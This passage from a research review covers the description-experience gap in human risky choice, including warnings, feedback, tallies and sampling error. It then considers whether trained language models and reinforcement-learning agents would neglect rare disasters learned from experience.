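The experiments by Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) are a more direct test, because everyone in the experience group saw outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. The gaps in these experiments were 18.7 and 22.7 points (both in the table), about as large as in ordinary studies with a safe option. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain them, since de Palma and colleagues report that people's estimates of the frequencies they had seen were quite accurate.

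It is less clear what the participants could conclude from those frequencies. Wulff and colleagues list the procedure as sampling without replacement, which is like dealing out a whole deck of cards. But *Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020) describes it as sampling with replacement. In that case, people saw the exact probabilities but could not have known they were exact.

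To avoid these complications, Wulff and colleagues searched their data for trials in which people's samples happened to be accurate. They found 3,681 such trials, 8.9% of the total, and the gap remained. It also appeared in five of the six problems that had at least 40 accurate trials.

However, their definition of accuracy was loose. The observed frequency of the non-zero payoff had to be within a tenth of its true probability, so for a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.8, anything from 72% to 88% counted. The Haifa student who saw seven 4s and one 0 would qualify because 87.5% of her draws were 4s, even though she saw the 0 in only 12.5% of her draws instead of 20%. Sampling error could therefore explain some of the remaining gap in these trials, although Wulff and colleagues note that the gap did not necessarily shrink as the observed frequencies came closer to the true ones.

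### Descriptions that work like experience

Part of the remaining gap may arise because the two formats direct attention differently. A description such as "32 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0" mentions each outcome once, while a matching sequence of ten draws shows nine 0s and one 32. If people give more weight to what they attend to, they will give the rare outcome more weight when they read the description than when they see the draws.

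Fox and colleagues (2013), summarised by de Palma and colleagues, tested a version of this idea with a gamble that pays $150 if a 12-sided die lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing. People who read that description chose as prospect theory predicts. When a table listed the payoff for each face separately, so that readers saw $150 twice and $0 ten times, preferences reversed and looked much like those of people who learn from experience. Nobody had sampled anything, and both descriptions gave the same odds.

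Conversely, people who drew coloured cards and found out only afterwards what each colour paid chose much like people who read ordinary descriptions. They had to think about how common each colour was before they knew what it paid. These results suggest that experience is not essential to the gap and that a long list of outcomes can have a similar effect.

### Whether people underweight what they saw

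Researchers have fitted weighting curves to people's choices to find out how they weight the frequencies they observed. Wulff and colleagues reviewed 32 such analyses of choices from experience. Of these, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, 3 found overweighting that was weaker than in description, 1 found roughly linear weighting, and 2 were inconclusive.

Even the three studies that found overweighting of rare outcomes after sampling had different results. Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv (2011) let people sample a gamble and then showed them a list of all its possible outcomes, including any they had not drawn. People overweighted rare outcomes in both description and experience, but gave gambles lower weights overall after sampling. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) and Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig (2016) used designs closer to ordinary free sampling, with many choices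 between two risky options. They found stronger overweighting in experience than in description, the reverse of the usual gap.

All three studies used a weighting function with two parameters:

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

A lower $\gamma$ distorts the curve more, and a lower $\delta$ reduces the weight of the better outcome at every probability. The table shows the weight of a 10% chance of the better of two gains, calculated from the fitted values that Wulff and colleagues list.

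| Study and data | Weight in description | Weight in experience |
|---|---|---|
| Abdellaoui and colleagues | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Glöckner and colleagues, earlier data of their own | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| Glöckner and colleagues, experiment 1 | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Glöckner and colleagues, experiment 2 | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Glöckner and colleagues, experiment 3 | 16.1% | 23.9% |
| Glöckner and colleagues, data from Erev and others (2010) | 20.8% | 12.3% |
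| Kellen and colleagues | 16.0% | 18.1% |

The comparison within each row is more informative than the values themselves, because these models also estimate how people value money, and the estimates affect each other. Even so, Glöckner and colleagues' method produced the reversed gap in their own four data sets and the usual gap in someone else's. The reversal therefore seems to depend on something about the experiments as well as on how the curve is fitted.

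The size of the remaining gap may well depend on the type of problem. When Wulff and colleagues fitted probability-weighting curves to their pooled data, choices from experience were consistent with roughly linear weighting if one option was safe and with overweighting of rare outcomes if both were risky. Choices from description showed overweighting in both cases. Wulff and colleagues advise caution about these fits, partly because most of the data sets contain too few varied problems to estimate such curves reliably.

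People's doubts about the safe option may also matter. Someone who has pressed a button seven times and seen a 3 each time cannot be sure that it always pays 3. If she imagines that it occasionally pays less, and gives that possibility too much weight, she may prefer a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Researchers would record her choice as underweighting the gamble's rare 0, when she had overweighted a bad outcome that did not exist. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, cite Glöckner and colleagues for this interpretation.

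The answer can also depend on the fitting method. Markant and colleagues (2015) analysed the data from Erev and others in the table using a different weighting function, modelled people's sampling together with their choices, and found underweighting.

Averaging over people can create another false impression. Aydogan and Gao give an example in which everyone draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize. Half of them never see the prize and half see it once, so the observed frequencies are 0% and 20%. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, these frequencies get weights of 0 and 0.261, which average 0.13. A stated 10% gets 0.186. The group that sampled therefore appears to give the prize less weight than a group that read the odds, even though both use the same curve and the sampled frequencies average the true 10%.

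### Forty cards from a known deck

*An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to separate these explanations. Its 198 participants, divided into five groups, chose repeatedly between sure sums of money and gambles represented by decks of coloured cards. Everyone knew what payoff each colour stood for. One group read the percentage of each colour, and the other four saw cards one at a time.

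In the most informed of these four groups, people saw all 40 cards in the deck, knew this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen when they chose. Another group saw the same 40 cards without the record, so they had to rely on memory. A third had the record but did not know that the 40 cards were the whole deck. The last group had a record of only 18 cards, too few to match the true proportions.

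To measure the gap, Cubitt and colleagues looked at each person's first choice in the six gambles with a rare outcome, which were offered against sure sums equal to their expected values. The share of choices consistent with overweighting the rare outcome was on average 9.35 percentage points lower in the four groups that saw cards than in the description group, which read the odds. This gap is close to the meta-analytic average. When each card group was compared separately with the description group, only the group with 18 cards differed significantly, and that difference came from cases in which the rare colour had appeared less often than its true frequency.

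This is weaker evidence than it seems that sampling error explains the whole gap, because the groups had only about 40 people each. The group without a record differed from the description group by slightly more than the average gap in the literature, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could not reliably detect a gap of the usual size, so failing to find one does not show that it is absent. Cubitt and colleagues make a similar concession, since every added feature of experience moved choices in the expected direction.

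They then fitted weighting curves to all the choices. In every group that saw the full deck, people generally overweighted rare events. The main exception was the rarest winning card, one in 40, in the group without a record. That group gave it significantly less weight than the description group did, although this was one of many comparisons. The exception is interesting because someone who relies on memory of past experience is in much the same position as that group. None of the gambles involved losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also overweight a rare loss they had seen at its true rate.

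### Statistical confidence

People learn less from even an accurate sample than from a stated probability, and Klingebiel and Zhu argue that this difference accounts for part of the gap. Their example is a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns $12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She knows of five similar launches, one of which succeeded. On average, the new product earns more if its chance of success is above one in six.

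If someone tells her that the chance is exactly 20%, she can be certain that the new product has the higher expected value. After one success in five launches, she can't. Suppose that, before seeing any launches, she considers every success rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that the true rate is too low to justify the launch is then

$$P(\theta \leq 1/6) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 - 6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 0.26$$

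Klingebiel and Zhu call this the manager's statistical confidence that the old product is better. With ten successes in 50 launches, it would still be 22%. A manager who stays with the old product because of this doubt would appear to underweight the rare success.

Two experiments tested the idea, one with 214 students and another with 299 people recruited online. One group drew samples, a second read the records of those samples, and a third read the same frequencies as exact probabilities. Everyone knew the possible payoffs, and people who sampled had a record of their draws on screen. Neither group of readers sampled, so the difference between them measures the effect of having to infer the odds.

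In the direct count of choices, this accounted for about a third of the gap. The rest was a difference between people who drew the samples and people who read about them. In both experiments, people who read sample records were also more likely to make the choice that looks like underweighting when the sample gave stronger statistical evidence that the chosen option had the higher expected value.

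The division into thirds is imprecise. The odds of an underweighting choice were 1.58 times as high for people who drew samples as for people who read probabilities (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.26). They were 1.36 times as high as for people who read sample records, but this difference could be due to chance (0.96 to 1.95). The comparison between drawing samples and reading records is also less well controlled than the one between reading records and reading probabilities, because the readers were randomly assigned to records or probabilities, while the people who drew samples took part earlier.

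The explanation also has a theoretical weakness. Starting from the same prior, a manager who has seen one success in five launches should expect a success rate of 2/7, or about 29%. This makes the new product worth about 3.4 million dollars on average, compared with 2.4 million for a manager who knows the rate is 20%. Someone who maximizes expected value should therefore find the launch more attractive after the small sample than after learning the true rate. The 26% matters to people who want to avoid picking the worse option, but it doesn't justify underweighting as a way to earn more.

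Cubitt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, in first choices or in fitted weights, between people who knew they had seen the whole deck and those who did not. Klingebiel and Zhu nevertheless cite the study as showing that the two groups chose differently, and treat this as evidence that people respond to small differences in confidence.

Two other findings fit the explanation better. Klingebiel and Zhu report that Hau and colleagues (2010) found a smaller gap with samples of 50 than with samples of 5, and that Jarvstad and colleagues (2013) found no significant gap when people had 300 draws. Sampling error predicts the same pattern, so these results do not distinguish between the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters for a system that learns from millions of outcomes, because both causes would be negligible for any event that appears many times in its training.

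### The best and worst outcomes

Experience can also increase an outcome's influence. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, showed this with gambles that contained no rare events. Students chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or 0 with equal probability. Two other doors took away the same amounts with the same probabilities. The students also chose between written versions of these options.

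When they read the odds, the students tended to play safe with gains and gamble with losses, as people usually do. With the doors they did the opposite, gambling more for gains than for losses. The difference between the two formats was clear among the 56 students whose data Ludvig and Spetch kept. Sampling error cannot explain it, because the risky doors had given the better outcome 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses. In a second experiment, 27 people first learned the doors' outcomes and then made all their choices without feedback. The reversal remained, so it does not depend on the excitement of having just won or lost.

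If people value money at face value, the risky gain is worth $40\pi$, where $\pi$ is the weight they give the 40, and it is better than a sure 20 when $\pi$ is above one half. The risky loss is worth $-40\pi$, so the same weight makes it worse than a sure loss of 20. Extra weight on the largest gain and the largest loss therefore explains both halves of the pattern. Ludvig and Spetch suggested instead that people who learn from experience value amounts of money differently, which would also fit these results.

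Memory is another possible source of the extra weight. Klingebiel and Zhu cite work by Madan and colleagues (2014) in which people seem to remember rare extreme events as happening more often than they did. The research did not directly compare experience with description, so it does not show how much this memory bias would reduce the usual gap. But the bias matters for disasters, which are by definition among the worst outcomes anyone has seen. An agent whose memory worked this way could overweight a disaster it had experienced, however rare.

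The effect is evidently too weak in some settings to prevent neglect. In Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, the loss of 10 was the gamble's most extreme outcome, but players usually took the gamble anyway.

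## What people do when a description and their own experience are both available

Most of the experiments so far kept the two sources apart, so that one group read the odds and another learned about them by pressing buttons. Outside the laboratory, people often have both. A family doctor, for example, has read the vaccine leaflet and vaccinated hundreds of children. Similarly, an AI system that receives a claim about an enormous stake will already have learned from many ordinary outcomes. Experiments that give people both sources are the closest human precedent for the AI system's situation.

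### A warning after fifty safe rounds

In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest label warning for cisapride, a stomach drug. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) cites a study in which use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Because repeat users may differ from new ones in more than experience, Barron and colleagues recreated the situation in an experiment with two buttons.

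Participants chose between two buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking away $15. Before the first round, the early group read a warning that stated the chance of the loss. The late group read the same warning after round 50 and was told it had been true all along.

From then on, both groups had seen the same warning and played the same number of rounds. The order of this information makes no difference to someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and 50 safe rounds are very weak evidence against the warning. If the warning is true, the probability of 50 safe rounds is 0.999^50, or about 95%. A player who initially thought the warning equally likely to be true or completely false should still give it a 49% chance of being true after seeing them.

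In the first experiment, people saw only their own payoffs. The group warned early took the risk in 44% of the last 50 rounds and the group warned late in about 63%, a difference that was only marginally significant. The late warning had some effect, since that group had taken the risk in 84% of rounds before reading it.

The second experiment showed people what both buttons paid, so they could learn about the risky button even when they avoided it. The figures were 53% for the early group and 80% for the late group. Both experiments excluded the few people who saw the loss, which could bias the comparison because people who gamble more are more likely to see it. A third experiment therefore subtracted any loss only at the end, so nobody saw one while playing and all 46 participants stayed in the analysis. The figures were 46% for the early group and 71% for the late group.

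Recency would predict the opposite result, because the late warning was the more recent information. Habit explains part of the difference, since people tended to repeat their previous choices and the late group had spent 50 rounds pressing the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that these earlier choices account for about 80% of the difference in the round just after the late warning, but only 10% to 30% on average over the last 50 rounds. The rest comes from a lasting difference in how willing the groups were to take the risk.

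In their fourth experiment, people only watched outcomes for the first 50 rounds. The timing of the warning then had no significant effect, and Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning has an advantage only if it comes just as people start making decisions. That may be right, but the early group now took the risk in 77% of rounds, which left the late group little room to exceed it. The early group had read the warning before watching, and 50 safe outcomes that neither earned nor cost them anything seem to have largely undone its effect.

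A final group of 50 people read a full description of both buttons and had no experience with either. Those who had to commit to 100 plays of one button chose the risky one 28% of the time, and those who could divide the 100 plays between the two chose it 24% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the earlier experiments, because someone who commits to 100 risky plays faces a 9.5% chance of losing $15 at least once, whereas someone who chooses round by round faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each time and may never add those chances up.

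These experiments show that safe experience weakens the effect of a warning. But the people who kept pressing the risky button were not necessarily making a mistake, because it paid more on average (about 11.5 cents).

### Knowing the odds and seeing the outcomes

The warned players had to discover the ordinary payoffs for themselves, but in other experiments people read a full description of a gamble and then play it repeatedly. Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008), in *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, gave two groups the same fully described gambles and showed only one group the outcome of each choice. The group that saw outcomes gave small probabilities less weight than the group that did not.

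In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) make the stronger claim that people neglect the description once they have feedback, whether the problem is simple or complex. Two learning models that used only the observed outcomes could account for the choices. But *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (2018) reports that complexity does change how much descriptions matter, though their influence does not steadily rise or fall as complexity increases. Its learning model, which also used the descriptions, fitted people's choices better than earlier models.

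The most detailed figures come from *From anomalies to forecasts*, which Erev, Ert and three colleagues published in 2017 as part of a series of competitions to predict people's choices. Participants read a description of each problem and then chose 25 times. They saw no outcomes for the first five choices, but from the sixth choice on they saw what both options had paid. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble in six of the thirty problems, taken from the published results, *The Thirty Problems Studied in Experiment 1*.

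| Sure option | Gamble | First five choices, no feedback | Last five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 at 0.05, otherwise 0 | 48% | 64% |
| 1 | 20 at 0.05, otherwise 0 | 39% | 29% |
| 1 | 100 at 0.01, otherwise 0 | 47% | 39% |
| 2 | 101 at 0.01, otherwise 1 | 55% | 42% |
| 3 | 4 at 0.8, otherwise 0 | 42% | 65% |
| 19 | 20 at 0.9, otherwise −20 | 13% | 21% |

In all six problems, feedback shifted choices as if people had come to give the rare outcome less weight. The shift was quick in the first problem, where people chose the gamble 63% of the time in the first five rounds with feedback. About 77% of players will see no loss of 20 in five rounds. In the two problems with a 1% prize, about 82% will see no prize in 20 rounds. Many people therefore acted as if the rare outcome mattered less because it had not happened yet, although they had read exactly how likely it was.

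Erev describes the first reaction to a description as oversensitivity to rare outcomes, but this oversensitivity is less clear than the shift after feedback. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, 80% of people chose a sure loss of 5 over a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. In the first problem here, only about half chose the sure loss, and in the second, most people turned down a 5% chance of 20 from the start.

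The last problem in the table suggests that people do not judge only by which option usually pays more. The gamble beats the sure 19 in 90% of rounds, but people still refused it 79% of the time after feedback. Someone who recalled nine random outcomes would gamble 63% of the time in the first problem, very close to the observed figure, but 39% in this one, nearly twice the observed figure. Perhaps the description still made people less willing to gamble, or they may simply have noticed how much worse the gamble was on average (16 against 19). Distinguishing these explanations would require a group that learned only from experience.

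### When more information makes people bolder

After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, people who insured their homes lowered their estimates of the risk as information about earthquakes spread. If people take too much risk because their own experience is short, showing them what happened to everyone else should instead make them more careful, and public maps of accidents and wildfires rest on that assumption. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) tested whether summaries alone could have an effect like the one seen after the earthquake.

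The students saw a screen with two areas of 130 buttons each. Pressing a button in the safe area usually cost 2 pence, but cost 8 pence with probability 0.005. Pressing one in the risky area usually cost 1 penny, but cost 200 pence with probability 0.005. The two areas were about equally good on average, and these odds stayed on the screen for all 200 rounds. One group saw only the results of their own presses. A second group also saw one randomly chosen result from each area every second round. A third saw a tally of the latest results from all 130 buttons in each area.

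The students who saw tallies chose the risky area 34% more often than those who saw only their own results, and those who saw single random results chose it 39% more often. When the risky area instead cost 3 pence half the time and 1 penny otherwise, the extra information made no significant difference, so the increase in risk taking depended on the bad outcome being rare.

The students who saw tallies had plenty of evidence that the large loss was real. A tally of 130 draws, each with a 0.005 probability of losing 200, includes at least one such loss about 48% of the time. Over the experiment, these students would have seen about 65 such losses among 13,000 results from the risky area. The students who saw single random results would have seen an average of 0.5 such losses in that extra information. Yet both groups took more risk than the students who received no extra information, and to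 a similar extent.

Yechiam and colleagues explain this by the frequency of good and bad results. Almost every line of the tally shows the risky area doing better, and people who judge by how often that happens become more confident in it. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a loss is less likely just after one has happened, is a poor explanation because people who saw a loss in the tally took slightly less risk on the next round, and two or more losses had about the same effect as one.

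The second and third experiments gave weaker support. In the second, 93 students started deep in the safe area and saw extra results only from the risky one. Risk taking rose by 22% with tallies and 17% with single results. In the third, with 70 students, the rare loss was 300, which made the risky area about 25% worse on average. Risk taking rose by 16% with tallies and 22% with single results. The overall effect was marginally significant in each experiment and borderline (p = 0.05) when Yechiam and colleagues combined them.

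If the effect is real, some descriptions can act like experience. A tally such as "129 buttons lost 1 and one lost 200" is a description, but it keeps the common outcome in view, like the table of die faces that Fox and colleagues used. Stated odds and a tally can both describe the same hazard accurately, but the tally can make people less cautious, as more experience can.

It is uncertain whether tallies would have this effect on people with no experience of their own, because every student in these experiments was also pressing buttons. But the difference between the groups appeared within the first 25 rounds of the first two experiments, so the effect may need very little experience.

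### Reading about one option and trying the other

In all these experiments, the description and the experience were of the same option. But people often have a description of one option and experience of another, as when a patient compares a familiar medicine with a new one she has only read about. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur studied such choices in two experiments, with 219 students and 248 people online (*Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, 2025, Max Planck Institute for Human Development, University of Konstanz and other institutions).

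One group read about both options, a second sampled both, and a third, mixed group read about one and sampled the other. People in the mixed group gave rare events no more weight in the option they had read about than in the one they had sampled, so the usual gap, in which described rare events get more weight, did not appear. In the first experiment, the share of choices consistent with overweighting was 51% when the rarest event was in the described option and 53% when it was in the sampled one. In the second experiment, it was 53% in both cases.

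The usual gap was also absent from the other two groups, so this result doesn't show that mixing the two sources removes it. In the first experiment, choices consistent with overweighting were more common among people who sampled both options (55%) than among those who read about both (49%). In the second, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Tiede and colleagues attribute the absence of the usual gap to the large samples people drew and to the many problems that offered two risky options, for which earlier work had found a small or reversed gap.

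In the first experiment, the fitted weighting curves gave a 10% chance a weight of 14.2% for people who only read descriptions, 18.5% for people who only sampled, and 16.3% for the mixed group. Within the mixed group, the curves for the described and the sampled option did not reliably differ, so people seem to have put the two options on a common scale to compare them. In the second experiment, however, the mixed group's curve matched that of people who only read, so the intermediate weighting in the first experiment is not a firm result. Neither experiment found a general preference for the described or the sampled option.

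Something similar may happen between people. *When Experience Meets Description* (2017) looked at pairs in which one person read about a gamble and the other sampled it. It reports that both people made concessions to reach a decision, which reduced their individual biases.

Sampling error can still bring the gap back. Tiede and colleagues simulated mixed choices and found a gap of 1.5 percentage points with 20 draws from the sampled option, but 4.9 points with five. In an earlier study they describe, Ert and Trautmann (2014) asked people to choose between a described gamble and a sampled one with identical odds. The more likely the prize was, the more often people picked the sampled gamble, as the usual gap predicts. That analysis did not account for what each person had seen, so small samples may fully explain the result.

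People may sometimes disregard their own experience and rely on the description alone. Tiede and colleagues mention work by Garcia and colleagues (2023) in which people learned about one option through feedback before they saw a described alternative. It is conceivable that these people chose the described option whenever its expected value was positive, regardless of what they had learned about the other. Tiede and colleagues found no sign of this in their own data, but their participants could already see the description of one option while they sampled the other.

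### When words prevail

Descriptions influenced people most when they had no experienced outcomes to compare them with, and more before a habit had formed than after. Experience had more influence than the description when people saw repeated payoffs from the described option, and when that option usually paid well. Even then, the description usually still had some effect, as the late warnings show. When the description and the experience concerned different options, neither consistently had more influence.

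This makes it hard to predict how people would respond to a claim about a vast stake. Such a claim is usually about an action whose worst or best result the listener has never seen, so it resembles the warning about the $15 loss. But in every experiment here, the stated odds were exact and true, and they came from experimenters who had built the gamble and had no obvious reason to lie. Players in the third warning experiment could not see the loss while they played, but the experimenters knew how likely it was.

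Nobody can be sure that a description of an outcome is accurate if the outcome has never been observed. A listener must first decide whether to believe the speaker, and a long safe record might then count as evidence against the claim rather than just making it less vivid. These experiments cannot separate the two effects because they gave people little reason to doubt what they read.

The experiments also leave out most of the range of stakes and probabilities that matter. The largest loss in the warning experiments was $15, and the smallest probability was 1 in 1,000. Yechiam and colleagues raised their rare loss from 200 to 300 between the second and third experiments, but they also doubled the number of rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger loss. It is still unknown whether people who have learned to disregard a warning would heed it if the stake were a million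 times larger.

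## What counts as description and as experience for a trained network

In the human experiments, it was usually obvious who had read the odds and who had experienced the outcomes. The distinction is less obvious for a language model because stated odds, a list of past payoffs and a running record of the model's own choices can all appear as text in its prompt. Rewards in training don't reach the model as text. Before asking whether the human findings apply, we need to know which of these a choice depends on, and whether the system calculates anything when it chooses.

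### Calculation and habit

An explicit expected-utility maximizer calculates the expected utility of every option before it chooses. It is a special case of an optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learned-heuristic agent need not contain any such calculation. Training has shaped patterns that link situations to choices, and these patterns can work well even if nothing inside the agent represents a probability. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast between plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and humans, who also search for ways to reach their goals.

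On this definition, behaviour alone cannot show which kind of system we have. The bottle cap in their example keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. Likewise, a system following a good rule of thumb could make the same choices as a maximizer in every problem anyone has tried. A single language model can also be either kind of system at different times. If it writes out 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and takes the gamble because 3.2 is more than 3, it has calculated, although it learned the habit of calculating in training. The same model might not calculate at all when it has to answer at once.

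Behaviour can still be evidence, but it is stronger evidence against maximization than for it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the four axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four chooses as if maximizing some expected utility, and anyone who reliably violates one is not an expected utility maximizer. Problems 1 and 2 of the Haifa experiment test the independence axiom.

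Another test is to raise a gamble's possible loss from 10 to 10,000 and change nothing else. A maximizer will eventually refuse the gamble unless larger losses stop mattering to it, but an agent that follows Blavatskyy's head-to-head rule will never refuse it because of the larger loss.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports widespread violations of the axioms, but fewer when models reasoned more before answering. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a utility function predicts larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

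A model that answers questions about outcomes consistently may not act on those answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

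A maximizer with those preferences has a reason to write better for the outcome it ranks high. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the version written for that outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models had room to improve, since urging them to do well raised the quality in 25 of the 28 combinations.

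A maximizer that doubted the sponsor's promise might have behaved the same way. But the models did respond to some consequences, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that earlier training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the decline looks more like a learned aversion than a calculation from the ranking.

### Four sources of odds

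| Source | What the model receives | Closest human case | Do its own choices affect what it sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | Outcomes and probabilities in the prompt | Reading a description | No |
| Outcome history | A list of past payoffs in the prompt | Reading a record of someone else's draws | No |
| Session feedback | The payoff of each choice, added to the text so far | Repeated choice with feedback | Yes |
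| Training rewards | Numbers that change its weights | Habits formed by past choices | Usually |

Outcome histories are the easiest to mistake for experience. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, replace a statement such as "70% chance of $100" with a list of 20 or 100 simulated payoffs. They avoided live interaction because it would have introduced other differences, and they measure what they call a description–history gap.

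The separate name is sensible. Hertwig and Wulff define descriptions as symbols outside the mind that an author has produced, and experience as living through events. A list in a prompt has an author, and the model did nothing to bring about the payoffs on it. But Hertwig and Wulff also treat description and experience as two ends of a continuum, and a list that repeats the common outcome many times is closer to experience than a percentage is. The nearest human cases are the participants who read other people's sample records in Klingebiel and Zhu's study and those who read a table of die faces in Fox and colleagues' study. The people who read the table reversed their preferences although they had sampled nothing. So if a language model chooses differently after reading a list, the format alone may explain it.

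Session feedback is closer to the button experiments. When Horowitz and Plonsky let language models choose repeatedly, the models could respond to what they had just earned. But a model's weights stay fixed during the session. What the model learns about the gamble is in the session's text, and is lost when the session ends unless someone saves that text.

Training rewards affect the network more permanently, but their effect is harder to interpret. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard methods reduce most feedback to a single number, from which the network must implicitly infer what it should have done differently. The network has no list of past episodes to consult afterwards, so a disaster in one episode out of 100,000 leaves only a slight change in how it tends to act.

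The prediction that agents neglect disasters from their own experience is mainly about what they learn from rewards during training. Experiments that give an agent a history of outcomes are much easier to run, but they don't test that kind of learning.

### Answers copied from people

A language model also learns from human writing, which could make its choices resemble people's even without payoffs. Kahneman and Tversky's problems have appeared in textbooks, articles and forum posts for decades, often with the majority answer. A model trained on them may reproduce people's answers to described gambles without weighting any probability. Human writing also doesn't report events in proportion to their frequency. Plane crashes, for example, get far more coverage than safe landings.

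In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) show that a model fitted to human choices can reproduce a human pattern in a new task. They added a layer to LLaMA, a language model trained on trillions of words and word fragments, and fitted that layer to predict people's choices in two kinds of experiment. The data included over a million choices between described gambles and 67,200 choices by 60 people who learned from repeated outcomes.

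They then gave the model the problems that Garcia and colleagues had used, replacing the experienced option with a list of outcomes in the prompt. People in that study relied mainly on the described option, and so did the fitted model, which had seen no data from the task. The model was not rewarded for gambling well. However, the human pattern it matched was reliance on descriptions, not the overweighting of rare events.

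The same experiment also counts against the simplest version of the copying explanation. Despite its training on a vast amount of human text, LLaMA gave the two options equal weight before fitting and predicted people's choices slightly worse than random guessing. Models later trained on human demonstrations and ratings may be different.

Experimenters can test for copying by changing the problems. A model that has memorized answers should choose most like people on famous gambles, and less like them as the amounts and probabilities move further from the originals. Ge and colleagues altered the classic gambles for this reason. If an agent neglects a rare loss in a simulated world that nobody has written about, copying can't explain it.

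### Which human causes carry over

Missing the rare event carries over to every source except stated odds. If a disaster happens once in a million episodes, the probability that 100,000 training episodes contain no instance of it is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

If a case occurs once in a million episodes on average, training needs about 693,000 episodes for an even chance of including it at least once, and 4.6 million for a 99% chance. The system's average score may not show that the case is missing, because behaviour that would be disastrous in that case does not lower the score in the others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related, more general point that a low average error in training does not guarantee that the few most important outputs are right.

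People's habit of stopping early has no close counterpart in trained networks, because a model doesn't decide how long the list in its prompt is, and engineers usually decide how long training lasts. This also rules out optional stopping, where the learner decides when to stop based on the outcomes so far.

It is harder to find a counterpart in a trained network for people's reliance on a few remembered outcomes. A model that reads 100 payoffs in a prompt could in principle base its choice mostly on a few of them. The analogy is weaker for training. Some systems store past episodes and replay a random selection of them, but each replayed episode changes the weights only slightly, whereas a person who recalls three outcomes may base the whole choice on them.

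The hot-stove effect can occur both in training and within a session, whenever the system sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes. Engineers have long guarded against this, for example by making the agent take some actions at random. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early success in training a network to play video games, the agent began by acting entirely at random. The share of random actions then fell to a tenth over the first million frames and stayed there. Language models in a session have no such safeguard by default, and *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) finds that they tend to settle on the best option they have tried so far. When a gamble carries a rare loss, random actions also send the agent back to the gamble after it has learned to avoid it.

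### Long and short memories

Whether recency carries over depends on the step size, which engineers choose. The running-value model of recency from the human studies moves an estimate $Q$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new payoff. The same model is one of the simplest learning rules in machine learning, where $\alpha$ is called the step size. In the earlier example, where a gamble usually gained 1 but lost 10 with probability 0.1, the step size was 0.3 and four gains were enough to bring $Q$ back above zero after a loss.

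Suppose the learner sees every payoff, whatever it chooses, and takes the gamble over a sure 0 whenever $Q$ is above zero. In the long run, the average of $Q$ is the gamble's true mean, −0.1, for any fixed step size. What the step size changes is how widely $Q$ swings around that average. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_Q = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

where $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the payoffs, is 3.3 for this gamble. The last column of the table is approximate.

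| Step size $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of $Q$ | Share of rounds in which the learner gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | almost none |

All four learners get the same payoffs from the same gamble, but the first usually takes it and the last almost never does. The neglect therefore comes from the short memory, not from learning by experience itself.

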